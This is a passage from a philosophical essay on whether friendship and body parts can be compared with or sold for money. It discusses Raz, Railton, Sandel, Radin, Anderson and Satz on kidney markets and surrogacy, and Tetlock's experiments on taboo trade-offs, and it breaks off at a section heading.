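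*Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that exclusion has at most a small role, because the idea of excluding moral reasons conflicts with an attractive account of moral motivation. This objection matters more for the operation than for the yacht, since a mother's need is a moral reason and a taste for sailing is not. The article prefers to say that some reasons outweigh others or disable them. A disabled reason is no longer a reason, as when a friend cancels lunch and one's promise to be there lapses. Perhaps friendship disables the billionaire's offer. But someone who turns down the million may sensibly regret the summer home she will never have, which suggests that the money was still a reason to accept. (Michael Moore was blunter about exclusionary reasons, and called his paper for a conference in tribute to Raz *Requiem for a Concept*.)

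Exclusion does not explain indignation by itself, since Ann has no reason to be angry with the friend who told her about the investment. The billionaire's offer is different because loyalty to Eve excludes the money, and he is asking for disloyalty. This would make his offer offensive in the way a bribe is. It is less clear why merely asking her to think about it should offend. Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, and a person can think about a reason without acting on it.

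### Friends who do not think in prices

Someone who spends every dinner with a friend working out what she could have earned in that time will probably have worse dinners and, eventually, fewer friends. She might do better not to think this way, even if her sums are right. So a comparison can justify a habit without being part of the choices that the habit governs.

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) developed the best-known version of this idea. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist is committed to a life that has good consequences, but does not much care whether he thinks like a consequentialist. He can visit a friend because he misses her, not because the visit promotes the general good. But he would change how he lives if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

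*The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, presents Railton's idea as a reply to critics who say that utilitarians have "one thought too many". The phrase comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger and saves his wife, partly because he thinks morality permits it. She might have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough. Someone who refused the million after calculating that Eve was worth more would also have one thought too many. A sophisticated friend would refuse without calculating, and she need not be a consequentialist. It is enough that friendships are worth more than money and that people who don't price them have better ones.

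Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that the kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions under which they would end it, and not only on what they think about. Two men might have lunch with the same colleague every week and enjoy her company equally, but one of them would stop if she lost her influence over promotions. Even if he never thinks about this over lunch, he is a contact of hers and not a friend. Cocking and Oakley think that a consequentialist's friendships also depend on the wrong kind of condition, however warm his motives are.

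Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, replies that a consequentialist can take this into account. His friendships would be alienated, as Cocking and Oakley say, if he were ready to end each one as soon as it stopped being for the best. So if real friendships are worth having, he should become someone who wouldn't end them on those grounds. He should instead stay willing to change his general disposition towards friendship if that disposition turns out badly.

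This is a good reply, because conditions do not always spoil a friendship. Most people would drop a friend who turned out to be cruel, and that does not make their friendships worse. Eve has little to complain about if the sophisticated friend would reconsider only if having friends turned out to be a bad way to live. Her complaint would be much stronger if he were always ready to leave her for something slightly better.

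Mason's reply does not entirely remove the comparison with money. Suppose the billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who takes a pill that makes them willing to sell their friends. He is now trying to buy the disposition not to sell friends, so a sophisticated friend can no longer rely on it without asking whether it is worth keeping. She would have to compare a life with real friends and a life with more money. If friendship is emphatically better, she will refuse the pill, but she will refuse because of that ranking rather than because of her disposition.

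The two-level view explains why indignation is useful. People who lose their temper at such offers will probably receive fewer of them and be less tempted by the rest. But a friend is angry because she thinks the billionaire has insulted her and Eve, and the usefulness of her anger is no evidence that he has.

### Whether it is wrong to compare

The indignation would make more sense if making the comparison were itself wrong, since the billionaire would then offend just by inviting her to make it. Chang's case of the weed-chopping job in the outback is an argument against any norm forbidding such comparisons. Chang adds that even if there were one, a person could break it and still be a friend. Considering the offer might betray Eve, but friendships can survive a betrayal and sometimes deepen because of it.

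The thesis *What money can't buy* suggests that the purpose of a comparison matters. It rejects Raz's argument for incomparability but reconstructs it to support a different conclusion, that a friend must see his comparisons as having a more general purpose than gaining money. Given that purpose, he may decide that it is better to forgo a profit, however large. This fits ordinary experience, in which people often ask whether they are neglecting a friend for their careers, and the friend is more likely to be touched than offended. She would be offended if they asked how much money the friendship would fetch. A norm against asking that question would be much narrower than a norm against comparing friendship with money.

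More recently, the philosopher Kenneth Walden has considered a stronger restriction, which concerns people rather than friendships. It seems harmless to say that all persons have equal value, but then it is tempting to add up their values and conclude that several people are worth more than one. Here, Walden says, we begin to feel an "incipient dread of commodification". He explores the possibility that the mistake comes before the adding up, in comparing the value of persons at all, even to call them equal. One of his theses concerns comparisons between a person and any other entity, including a yacht.

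If comparing Eve with a yacht is a mistake, the billionaire's offer may be offensive because it seems to put a price on her. But he offered to pay for the end of a friendship, and the value of a friendship is not the value of the friend. A woman may decide that her friendship with a charming but unreliable man is no longer worth the trouble without thinking he matters any less as a person. So someone could refuse to compare Eve with money and still think her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars. The restriction on comparing people with money would explain her indignation only if asking the price of a friendship also treats the friend as something with a price. Whether it does probably depends on what people take such offers to mean, as Raz thought.

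## Markets in things that are said not to be for sale

Offers to buy a friendship occur mostly in philosophy. Offers to buy a kidney are real, and governments have to decide whether to allow them. Several critics of markets argue about such sales much as Raz and Anderson argue about friendship. They object to commodification, which means treating something as a thing to buy and sell, or just thinking of it in those terms. Their arguments usually have three steps:

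1. A good exists, or exists in its best form, only where people value it in a certain way.
2. Buying and selling the good leads people to value it in some other way.
3. A market in the good therefore degrades it or replaces it with something else.

None of these steps requires the good to be incomparable with money. If payment ruins a good, it does so whether or not the good was worth more than the price. The critics could therefore be right even if Chang's objections to Raz and Anderson succeed. But they have to show what selling does to a good, and that varies greatly between goods.

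Suppose Nadia has kidney failure and offers $50,000 for a kidney to Tom, a delivery driver who has two healthy ones and large debts. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids the sale. Semrau writes in *Kidneys Save Lives* that the ban had few drawbacks at first, because surgeons performed few transplants and expected donors to meet the demand. Better anti-rejection drugs have since greatly increased the number of patients who would benefit from a transplant, and donations fall short of the need.

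### What the buyer gets

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) begins *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* by contrasting friendship with kidneys. The money that would buy a friendship "dissolves the good I seek to acquire", he writes, but a bought kidney works as long as it is a good match.

Payment cannot buy affection because money is not a reason to like anyone. If Nadia paid Tom to be her friend, he would have a reason to visit her and laugh at her jokes, but she wanted him to come because he liked her. He might grow fond of her anyway, as paid carers often do, but she would have bought only the visits. This would be true whatever people in their society thought about payment.

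Tom's kidney, however, would filter Nadia's blood even if he despised her, so the first step of the argument, which is true of his affection, is false of his kidney.

Children are more like kidneys than like friends in that they can be bought. Sandel's 1998 Oxford lectures, also called *What money can't buy*, describe Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia who secretly sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. One couple drove eight hours from Ohio, paid him $1,000 and went home with a daughter. They could still love her after paying for her. There may be excellent reasons to forbid the sale of children, but buyers do get a child from such a sale.

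Votes are harder to classify. A bought vote counts as much as any other, so the buyer gets what he paid for. But if most people sold their votes, an election would no longer show citizens' political views. The argument therefore applies to voting as a practice but not to a single vote. Sandel adds that whether it applies depends on what elections are for. If they only add up people's interests, he sees no good reason to forbid selling votes, since a $500 bribe and a promised $500 tax cut appeal to the same interest.

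A critic of kidney sales can likewise say that the market spoils something other than the organ, though the main critics disagree about what it spoils.

### Money in the wrong sphere

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer is more concerned with the advantages money gives the rich than with how it affects the goods it buys. He holds that people should distribute a good according to their shared understanding of it. Medical care should go to those who need it and punishment to those who deserve it, while yachts can go to whoever pays. Inequality of wealth is fairly harmless if the rich can buy only luxuries such as yachts, but much worse if they can also buy verdicts, elections and the best surgeons.

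Societies block certain exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of Walzer's chapter on money, lists human beings, political power, criminal justice, the right to marry, and exemption from jury duty and military service among the things people may not buy. During the American Civil War, however, a drafted man could avoid military service by paying $300, which Sandel says was about a year's wages for a labourer.

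Walzer also includes love and friendship in his list of blocked exchanges, where they look out of place. The law has to stop people from buying verdicts because a bought acquittal frees the defendant just as well as an honest one, but it doesn't have to ban buying affection, because money can't secure it.

If shared understanding requires doctors to allocate kidneys by need, Nadia's $50,000 should not put her ahead of a sicker patient. This is an objection to her buying a kidney but not to Tom's selling one. A health service could pay Tom and give the kidney to whoever needed it most, so money would not affect who got treatment. To object to that, Walzer would need another of his categories, desperate exchanges, which people accept only because they have no decent alternative. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin discusses his view under this heading in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*.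 Tom's desperation, however, depends on his circumstances and would disappear if he became rich.

Walzer's appeal to shared understanding also has problems. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money, and that we should question what goods mean to us instead of taking it as given. In a kidney transplant, for example, the surgeon, the nurses and the drug makers are all paid, but the donor must give the kidney for free. Some people think this is right and others think it is absurd, so there may be no shared understanding for Walzer to appeal to. In Iran, where kidney sales are legal, he might have to say that they are fair.

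### Selling part of oneself

In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), Radin focuses more on the seller. She calls something market-inalienable if people may give it away but not sell it, as with human organs under the 1984 Act. She also distinguishes personal things from fungible ones, which an owner can swap for their market value without loss. A jeweller who sells a ring for its full price is no worse off, but a widow might be if the ring came from her husband.

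Radin thinks it does violence to people to treat their bodies, friendships or moral commitments as fungible, even if nobody sells anything. Her example is the legal scholar Richard Posner's economic analysis of rape, which treats a woman's bodily integrity as something she owns, with a price. The example is persuasive because the reasoning is wrong even if it leads to the right conclusion. An economist who reasons this way will probably still conclude that the law should punish rape, but he has to weigh the costs to the victim against the benefits to the rapist, and Radin objects to counting rape as benefiting anyone.

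It is less clear that selling a kidney requires such reasoning. Tom may regard his kidney as a spare part, or he may hate losing it and sell it to keep his home. Radin rejects the argument that selling something always changes it for the worse, because that argument would apply to nuts and bolts as much as to love. She takes more seriously the domino theory, her name for the view that commodified and uncommodified versions of a thing cannot coexist. Suppose kidneys sell for $50,000, and Nadia's sister gives her one. According to the theory, the sister is no longer giving Nadia life or health but something equivalent to $50,000, and people in the sister's position will be less willing to give.

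Radin does not assume that a market price drives out other ways of valuing a thing. She points out that many people value their homes for reasons other than money, although every home has a market price. Whether payment reduces giving is a question for experiments. In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of Radin's later book, the economist Kenneth Arrow objects that it is unclear how much talk of markets affects behaviour, and that fear of such talk could lead to limits on free speech. He also doubts that the state is better than individuals at deciding which goods are too personal to sell.

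Even if selling a kidney harms Tom, forbidding the sale may harm him more. Radin calls this the double bind. Her main example is poor women, who may be harmed by selling sexual services but also by a law that stops them. If the ban leaves them as poor as before, it protects an ideal to their detriment, and the people who benefit may be richer people concerned about the general tone of society. She concludes that justice requires redistributing wealth and power, but that we still need rules until that happens.

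Her compromise is incomplete commodification, in which money changes hands but the law restricts the market. She would decriminalise prostitution while forbidding pimping, recruitment and probably advertising. She would ban the sale of babies outright, because the babies have no choice in it and because parents might start to wonder what their own children would sell for if there were a baby industry. She would also ban paid surrogacy, at least provisionally.

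Kidneys seem closer to the first case than to the others. Tom is an adult choosing for himself, and a price for his kidney does not put a price on anyone's eyes, intelligence and predicted height, as a price for a baby might. Radin's reasoning could therefore support a scheme in which a public agency paid sellers a fixed sum and the law banned brokers and billboards. It could also support a ban on all kidney sales if the domino theory held for organs.

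### Market norms and the surrogate's contract

Anderson holds that goods call for different modes of valuing, such as love, respect and use, and she thinks markets suit only some of them. A course handout, Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, lists the five norms by which she identifies the market. People follow these norms when they deal with one another in ways that are:

- impersonal, so that neither side owes the other anything beyond the deal;
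- egoistic, so that each looks after their own interests;
- exclusive, so that the benefit goes only to the person who pays;
- want-regarding, so that the buyer's wishes count and the reasons behind them do not;
- oriented to "exit" rather than "voice", so that dissatisfied people leave instead of arguing for a change.

If Nadia and Tom follow these norms, she need not care what happens to him after the operation or explain why she should have the kidney rather than someone else. If Tom asks for too much, she can go to another seller. Many people would dislike this sale more than one in which she visited him in hospital and paid for his check-ups.

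But a payment does not have to bring all five norms with it. Doctors charge for their work and are still supposed to put the patient's health before their income. Anderson recognises this, and worries about profit-making firms that press the professionals they employ to perform unnecessary procedures on people who can pay. A hospital that paid Tom a fixed sum, looked after him for life and allocated his kidney by need would violate most of the market norms. Her objection would then apply to the current black market in kidneys, and much less to selling them as such.

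Her case against commercial surrogacy is stronger because it identifies something the contract itself damages. A surrogate agrees, for a fee, to carry a child and give it up at birth. Sandel's lectures describe the best-known dispute, in which Mary Beth Whitehead agreed to bear a child for William and Elizabeth Stern and then fled to Florida with the baby. A lower court in New Jersey enforced the contract. The state's Supreme Court invalidated the contract, comparing it to the sale of a child, but gave the father custody and Whitehead visiting rights.

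Anderson argues that commercial surrogacy contracts are wrong because they require the surrogate to repress any love she feels for the child. In her view, pregnancy rightly promotes an emotional bond, and paying a woman to prevent that bond turns her work into "a form of alienated labor". She also thinks such contracts treat parental rights as property that parents can transfer as they please, whereas parents actually hold those rights in trust for the child.

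This is close to the argument about friendship. If love is part of being a mother, and a contract pays someone not to love, the contract is aimed at the attitude that makes the relationship what it is. Yet not every surrogate has to fight such feelings, and some may carry a child partly for the sake of the couple who want it. In an overview of the surrogacy debate, Trespeuch (2026) cites research on carriers in India for whom surrogacy was less harmful to health and safety than the alternatives, and work on women who found it fulfilling under good conditions. These findings don't rebut Anderson's point about parental rights, but they make it hard to claim that payment always alienates a woman from her pregnancy.

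The argument about repressed love does not apply to kidney sales, because nobody is supposed to form an emotional bond with a kidney. If kidney sales are wrong, they must be wrong for another reason.

### Unfair or corrupting

Sandel distinguishes two objections to such markets that people often confuse. The first concerns fairness. If Tom sells his kidney because his family would otherwise lose their home, his consent is not truly voluntary. The second is that the sale corrupts something, whether or not the seller is poor. If Tom were rich, well informed and wanted the $50,000 for a sailing boat, the fairness objection would disappear, but someone who thinks that selling organs degrades the human body would still object.

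Sandel describes three attitudes to the body that lead to different policies on kidneys. Some people believe that transplanting an organ violates the body's sanctity, and they should oppose all transplants, including gifts. Others think that buying and selling organs encourages us to see our bodies as collections of spare parts. They can accept gifts, and also exchanges in which two patients swap willing donors who don't match them. A third group holds that we own our bodies and may sell what we like. The economist Alvin Roth, who designs such exchanges, treats people's repugnance at kidney sales as a fact to work around. Sandel replies that anyone who prefers swaps to sales on moral grounds needs some view about which repugnance is justified.

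In the 1998 lectures, Sandel admits that the corruption argument needs a separate defence for every good, and some way of finding out how people ought to value that good. If the answer comes from current social meanings, the objection to a market may vanish as people get used to the market. If it comes from the essential nature of a practice, critics will ask who decided what that nature is. Sandel proposes to reason by analogy and revise our judgements as we go. Someone who compares surrogacy with selling babies and selling sperm, for instance, may end up with doubts about sperm banks.

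He also connects corruption with the larger dispute about value, because all arguments from corruption, he says, deny that we can translate every good "without loss into a single measure or unit of value". His example is St Anne's, then a women's college in Oxford, where the older dons objected to overnight male guests in the 1970s. Embarrassed to give their moral reasons, they complained about the cost of hot water and mattresses. The college settled on a limit of three guests a week at fifty pence a night, and the *Guardian* ran the headline "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night".

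The story is a good argument against a common unit, but it does not show that propriety and hot water are incomparable. The dons presumably thought propriety mattered far more, which is why the fifty pence was ridiculous. Sandel needs only the weaker claim that such goods have no common unit, and a critic of kidney sales can accept that while ranking a healthy body well above a sailing boat.

It is still hard to say what the rich seller's kidney sale corrupts. He might think of his body as a set of spare parts, but another man might sell a kidney to pay for his daughter's operation and feel about his body exactly as a donor does. Sandel could say that a legal market would change how people in general think of their bodies, even if it did not change these two men, but that is a prediction and may be wrong. Sandel also accepts that the law need not forbid every morally objectionable sale, since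 a ban has drawbacks of its own.

### A convention that costs lives

In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue against semiotic objections to markets, which claim that buying or selling something expresses the wrong attitude, independently of any harm or exploitation. They reply that the meaning of money is a social convention, and that conventions can be bad.

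A story from Herodotus illustrates the first part of the reply. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their dead fathers, and they said no sum would persuade them. He then asked the Callatiae, who ate their dead fathers, how much they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. Each people refused at any price to do what the other did to honour the dead.

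Suppose that paying for a kidney expresses contempt for the body only because people read it that way, and that payment would bring in more kidneys. Patients would then be dying because of a convention. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that the usefulness of a market can give us reason to condemn the convention instead of the market. A family whose religion forbade blood transfusions would face a similar question if they came to see the prohibition as a custom rather than God's command.

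The argument depends on the empirical premise that payment would increase the supply, improve the quality or widen access. It works best where the stakes are high and the meaning of payment really is conventional, which is plausible for kidneys but not for affection. Even if everyone came to regard cash as the warmest of presents, Tom would still need some reason other than the money to like Nadia. The constitutive argument about buying friends therefore still holds, because it doesn't depend on what payment symbolises.

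Raz's argument about selling friends is more open to this objection, since he traces the insult to what taking cash stands for. But he can easily reply that nobody dies because friends refuse to sell each other, so there is little reason to change the convention that gives cash this meaning. People who value friendship may also be glad to have the convention.

### What a price expresses

The published replies to Brennan and Jaworski mostly look for a kind of meaning that does not depend on convention, or for a wrong that underlies the message. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that market symbolism varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits of a useful market. But he says many critics object to the wrong stance that some transactions embody towards a good, rather than to their symbolism. A slave-owner, for example, treats a person as property whatever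 his society takes the bill of sale to mean. This is a fair defence of Anderson, whose theory is about acting on the right reasons, not making gestures. For kidneys, though, Layman's distinction leaves open whether buying involves a wrong stance. Nadia's stance towards the organ is the same whether she buys it or receives it as a gift, and her stance towards Tom is objectionable mainly if she takes advantage of his debts.

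Sparks (2017) argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that one part of a transaction's meaning is never conventional, because people who trade always express a preference for what they get over what they give up. If a man sells his friend's secrets to a newspaper for $200, the sale shows how little he cared about keeping them, whatever the custom. By the same reasoning, Tom's kidney sale seems innocent, because it expresses a preference for one kidney and no debts over two kidneys and his present debts, which insults no one.

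Jonker discusses a related suggestion by Booth, who draws on Chang's work on parity, that anyone who accepts a market price for a good thereby communicates, regardless of convention, that the good is open to comparison in this way. Jonker notes that objecting to the person's acceptance of the comparison is not objecting to its communication, so the critic has to explain why the message is bad. If comparing a good with money is harmless, as Chang argues even for friendship, then so is letting others know that one has done it.

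*Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* more plausibly suggests that the message a market sends may cause or constitute another kind of wrong, and argues that critics of markets have usually had such cases in mind. Radin, for example, fears that selling sexual services would both symbolise and help enforce the subordination of women. Similarly, if most kidney sellers came from a few poor districts, people elsewhere might come to see those districts as a supply of organs and treat their residents accordingly. The residents would have a complaint even though the message was conventional, just as the victim of a racial slur does. Brennan and Jaworski could still say that the lives saved mattered more, but they would have to weigh those lives against a real harm and not just distaste.

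Another reply, *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, holds that the important meanings belong to goods and not to markets. A critic who accepts this can say that the human body deserves a certain kind of respect without claiming that money is always degrading, which answers the charge that anti-market arguments rest on a crude suspicion of money. It does not yet explain why Tom can respect his body while giving part of it away but not while selling it.

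The philosopher Vida Panitch returns to Radin's dilemma in *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025), which considers commodification together with exploitation and justice in an unjust world. She describes critics of commodification as holding that some goods should never have prices or follow market norms such as self-interest and ability to pay. She counts Walzer, Radin, Anderson, Sandel and the philosopher Debra Satz among these critics. Panitch says that their arguments vary, and Satz's differs most because it hardly relies on what goods mean.

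### Kidneys as collateral

In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, Satz agrees that selling destroys a few goods, such as friendship, but otherwise sees no close connection between how people value a good and whether they sell it. A religious person can buy a Bible without thinking that the price measures its worth, and someone who regards food as a basic human need can still buy spaghetti. Satz thinks one of the great virtues of markets is that people can trade a thing even when they disagree about what it means.

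In her own account, Satz (2010), *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, judges a market by four criteria: whether the people in it lack knowledge or the ability to choose for themselves, whether some of them are desperate, whether it does extreme harm to individuals, and whether it does extreme harm to society, especially by making it harder for people to live as equals. *Satz’ Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) explains that any market can be noxious if it does badly enough on one of these criteria, or on several together.

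Many actual kidney sales do badly on all four. Tom's debts make him vulnerable, and he may know little about the risks. *Troy Jollimore on Markets and Morality*, a review of Satz's book, cites a study of kidney sellers in India in which more than 86 per cent of participants suffered a substantial decline in health after the operation. Medical care in that trade was poor, so the results are a strong argument against it but a weaker one against a well-run clinic.

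Satz (2008) argues in *The Moral Limits of Markets* that even a well-run kidney market would leave people who don't want to sell with fewer options. Lenders could ask for a kidney as collateral. If a lender charged 10 per cent interest to borrowers who pledged a kidney and 25 per cent to those who refused, a borrower who refused would pay an extra $750 a year on a $5,000 loan, despite never wanting to take part in the market.

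Satz's chart in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) compares four ways of organising the supply of kidneys:

| Arrangement | Concern about weak agency | Concern about inequality | Concern about restricting others' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People buy and sell freely | High | High | High |
| The state buys kidneys and distributes them by need | High | Low | High |
| People sell now, for payment and removal after death | High | Low | Low |
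| Donors swap so that each patient gets a match | High | Low | Low |

Weak agency is a high concern in every row, including the swaps that few people oppose, so it is not enough by itself to condemn a market. The low score for inequality in the second row is debatable. Rich and poor patients would have the same chance of a kidney, but most of the sellers would probably still be poor.

In her reply to Sandel, Satz uses kidney swaps to argue that people's real concern is inequality. A chain of transplants had linked sixty people who bartered organs on behalf of relatives and friends, and hardly anyone found this repugnant. She thinks the important difference from a market is that nobody could buy a kidney. But the donors also gave up their kidneys for people they loved, and nobody made a profit, which is the difference that matters to Sandel.

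A different scheme would separate the two explanations. A health service would buy kidneys only from well-informed people with above-average incomes and give the organs to the patients who need them most, and the law would forbid using a kidney as collateral. This would remove most of the inequality, desperation and pressure on borrowers, but not any corruption. Many people would probably find the scheme odd but struggle to say whom it wronged. If so, Satz has explained most of the opposition to kidney sales.

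A ban on using kidneys as collateral would also weaken her strongest argument, though relatives or creditors might still point out that Tom had something he could sell. The argument also relies on a judgement about the body. Someone who won't pledge his car pays more for a loan too, and nobody thinks this is a reason to ban the sale of cars. According to Pomona College's notes on her article, she treats kidneys differently because a person's relationship to their body is important enough to deserve special protection from market forces. That is close to Radin's idea that some things are too personal to treat as fungible. This reason does not depend on what payment communicates, so it would still apply if people came to see a cheque for a kidney as a mark of respect.

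## Experiments on refused trades and on the effects of payment

Raz says that friends refuse money for a friendship and resent the offer. Critics of markets say that payment changes the thing sold, or people's reasons for giving it. Psychologists have studied the first claim and economists mostly the second. Either claim could be true without the other, since people might be outraged by an offer of cash for blood and still give as much as before, or they might take no offence and give less.

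### To compare is to destroy

In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) call a comparison or exchange a taboo trade-off if it violates people's deep intuitions about the sanctity of a relationship and the values that go with it. They summarize Raz's view as "to compare is to destroy" and quote him as saying that it is impoverishing to compare a marriage with an increase in salary.

One explanation for refused trades is that people organise social life in four ways. A family shares food without keeping accounts, an army goes by rank, friends take turns driving, and a shop charges prices. A trade becomes taboo when someone uses the terms of one arrangement to value something that belongs to another, as when a dinner guest asks his host what he owes for the meal.

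Fiske and Tetlock call two values constitutively incommensurable whenever people believe that setting one against the other undermines it. Because this definition depends on what people believe, friendships and yachts could meet it even if every close friendship were plainly better than every yacht. Fiske and Tetlock also suggest, from pilot data, that people object much more to prices in a sharing relationship than to sharing where they expect prices, and that they may even find such sharing nice. People take offence at a neighbour who charges for a cup of sugar, but not at a grocer who gives one away. Incomparability is symmetrical, so if people were reacting to it, it would be odd for them to object in only one direction.

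*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out comparisons. The definition combines infinite significance with incomparability, which Chang keeps apart, since a good of infinite significance would be better than money and therefore comparable with it.

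Their first experiment used 127 students from campus political groups, recruited between 1991 and 1994. Of these, 90 had consistent enough views to count as libertarians (12), conservatives (30), liberals (34) or Marxist socialists (14). They judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. On an outrage index from 1 to 7, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by any of the purchases, while the socialists disliked even some of the routine ones.

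The students also rated how willing they were to help a campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing if they had first read the list of taboo purchases, scoring about 5.6 instead of 4.4. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, and think that just thinking about such trades makes people feel tainted. They acknowledge that the list may instead have made the threat of baby markets seem more real.

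The experiment shows that many Americans react to some purchases much as Raz says friends react to the billionaire. But for the taboo purchases, the researchers chose things that nobody could legally buy or sell in the United States at the time, so some of the outrage may have been at the idea of breaking or repealing a law. The libertarians' reactions also make it hard to draw conclusions about value. If outrage showed that votes and money were incomparable, its absence among libertarians would presumably show that the two were comparable.

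### The hospital manager who took his time

The second experiment tests more directly whether people object to the weighing itself. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. Johnny, aged five, needs a liver transplant. In the taboo versions, Robert can spend $1 million to save Johnny or spend it on equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it only after much thought.

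Participants then rated Robert's decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an average level of outrage:

| What Robert chose | After long, difficult thought | Quickly and easily |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 3.05 | 4.43 |

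The result in the second row strongly supports Raz's view. Robert saves Johnny in both cases, but people were more than twice as outraged when he thought hard about the money first. When he had to choose between two boys, they preferred him to take his time. So people do not object to slow decisions in general, but they do object to some, even when the outcome is the one they want.

The story varied the speed and difficulty of the manager's decision together. A manager who agonises over whether to save a child or buy scanners seems to think the two are close in value, and anyone who thinks the child's life is far better will be appalled. If a friend took a week to choose between you and a set of golf clubs, you would mind because it would suggest that he didn't rank you far above them, and hearing that he found you and the clubs incomparable would hardly help.

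The Robert who decides quickly also fits Raz's view less well than he first seems to. He sees the decision as easy, which suggests that he thought Johnny's life was worth more than the scanners, yet he provoked the least outrage. A better test would state his reason for saving Johnny. In one version, he would say that a child's life is worth far more than a million dollars, and in another, that nobody can compare the two. If making the comparison is itself the offence, the first version should provoke more outrage, but few readers seem likely to object to it.

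Speed is poor evidence of incomparability for a similar reason. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner ran two experiments to test whether sacred values can make a decision easier because people refuse to trade them off. They found that difficulty and unpleasantness did not go together, so a choice could be upsetting without being hard. That describes the billionaire's offer well and fits what Beattie and Barlas found about choices between friendship and money.

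Reading about Robert also differs from dealing with a real friend. Johar argues in *The Price of Friendship* that studies based on written scenarios are inherently limited, because in real interactions people look for explanations of what others do. Someone whose friend offered to pay for a favour would probably wonder whether he was short of time or embarrassed to ask again, and might not be offended once she knew the reason.

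### The same trade in better words

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off will often accept it when it is presented as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A hospital administrator who wanted to refuse a child a $1 million treatment would do better to talk about the other children the money could save than about salaries.

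In Tetlock's research, about 90 per cent of those surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption rights, according to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on the work. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, reports that about 40 per cent of the firm opponents dropped their opposition to organ sales when the experimenter added two assurances. The sales would happen only if they saved lives that would otherwise be lost, and the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell their own.

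Calling all of these people hypocrites would be unfair, because the assurances changed the proposal as well as its description. They answered Satz's objections about desperation and inequality, so someone who opposed organ sales for those reasons ought to have changed her mind. The 60 per cent who did not are more likely to hold the kind of value Raz describes, though they may instead have doubted that the safeguards would work.

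Other experiments test how absolute such values are. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues ask people whether some harm is acceptable if it brings great enough benefits, or unacceptable however great the benefits. People who give the second answer have what Baron calls a protected value. Iliev and colleagues report that about a third of undergraduates at their university gave that answer about abortion. But when Baron and Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, fewer continued to endorse them. People with protected values also behaved much like everyone else when the chance of harm was small enough, which they would not do if the protected good were lexically superior to other goods.

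The wording of the question also affects the answers. When researchers asked whether it was less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, only 38 per cent of answers from people with protected values were sensitive to the number. When they asked whether it was worse for the harm to happen twice, 84 per cent were. For people without protected values, the figures were 48 and 74 per cent. These questions compare a harm with more of the same harm, not with money, but they show that people can seem to reject a comparison and then make it a moment later when the question is reworded.

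Other researchers asked people about a hypothetical dam whose opening would kill two species of fish and save twenty. People with protected values were less willing than others to open the dam when asked first for a yes or no, but more willing than others when asked about a series of possible losses. This finding may not be reliable, because Baron and Ritov failed to repeat it in an internet experiment.

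Iliev and colleagues conclude that people with protected values care about both acts and consequences, and that their answers depend on which they are attending to. This would explain why the same people can be both rigid and flexible. It also counts against the idea that they refuse trades because of a fixed belief in incomparability. Raz could reply that his claim is about friendship, which these experiments hardly address, and that people's views about their friends may be more stable than their views about fish.

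### What people do when they have to buy

Some purchases connected with love are unavoidable. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. People buying things that symbolised love chose better, more expensive items over cheaper ones they found equally appealing. They also searched less for lower prices and were less willing to haggle.

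Raz's account of symbols explains this rather well. A widower might feel that haggling £200 off the undertaker's price would be treating his wife's funeral like a used car. But he still compares the funeral with money, since he chooses one coffin over another and would choose a plainer one if the price were high enough. He avoids only the bargaining, and he may pay several hundred pounds to do so.

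People react similarly when some organisations behave commercially. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, note that consumers expect firms to make a profit, but that openly commercial marketing by a church or a drug company can distress them because they expect such bodies to put communal obligations first.

*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) gives a reason for caution about all this research. Most of it comes from settings where little is at stake, and people can treat a value as absolute when doing so requires no sacrifice. As the stakes rise, they have to compromise, because no society can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Tetlock and colleagues had already pointed out that what a community says about its sacred values may differ from what its members choose.

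### Selling a signature

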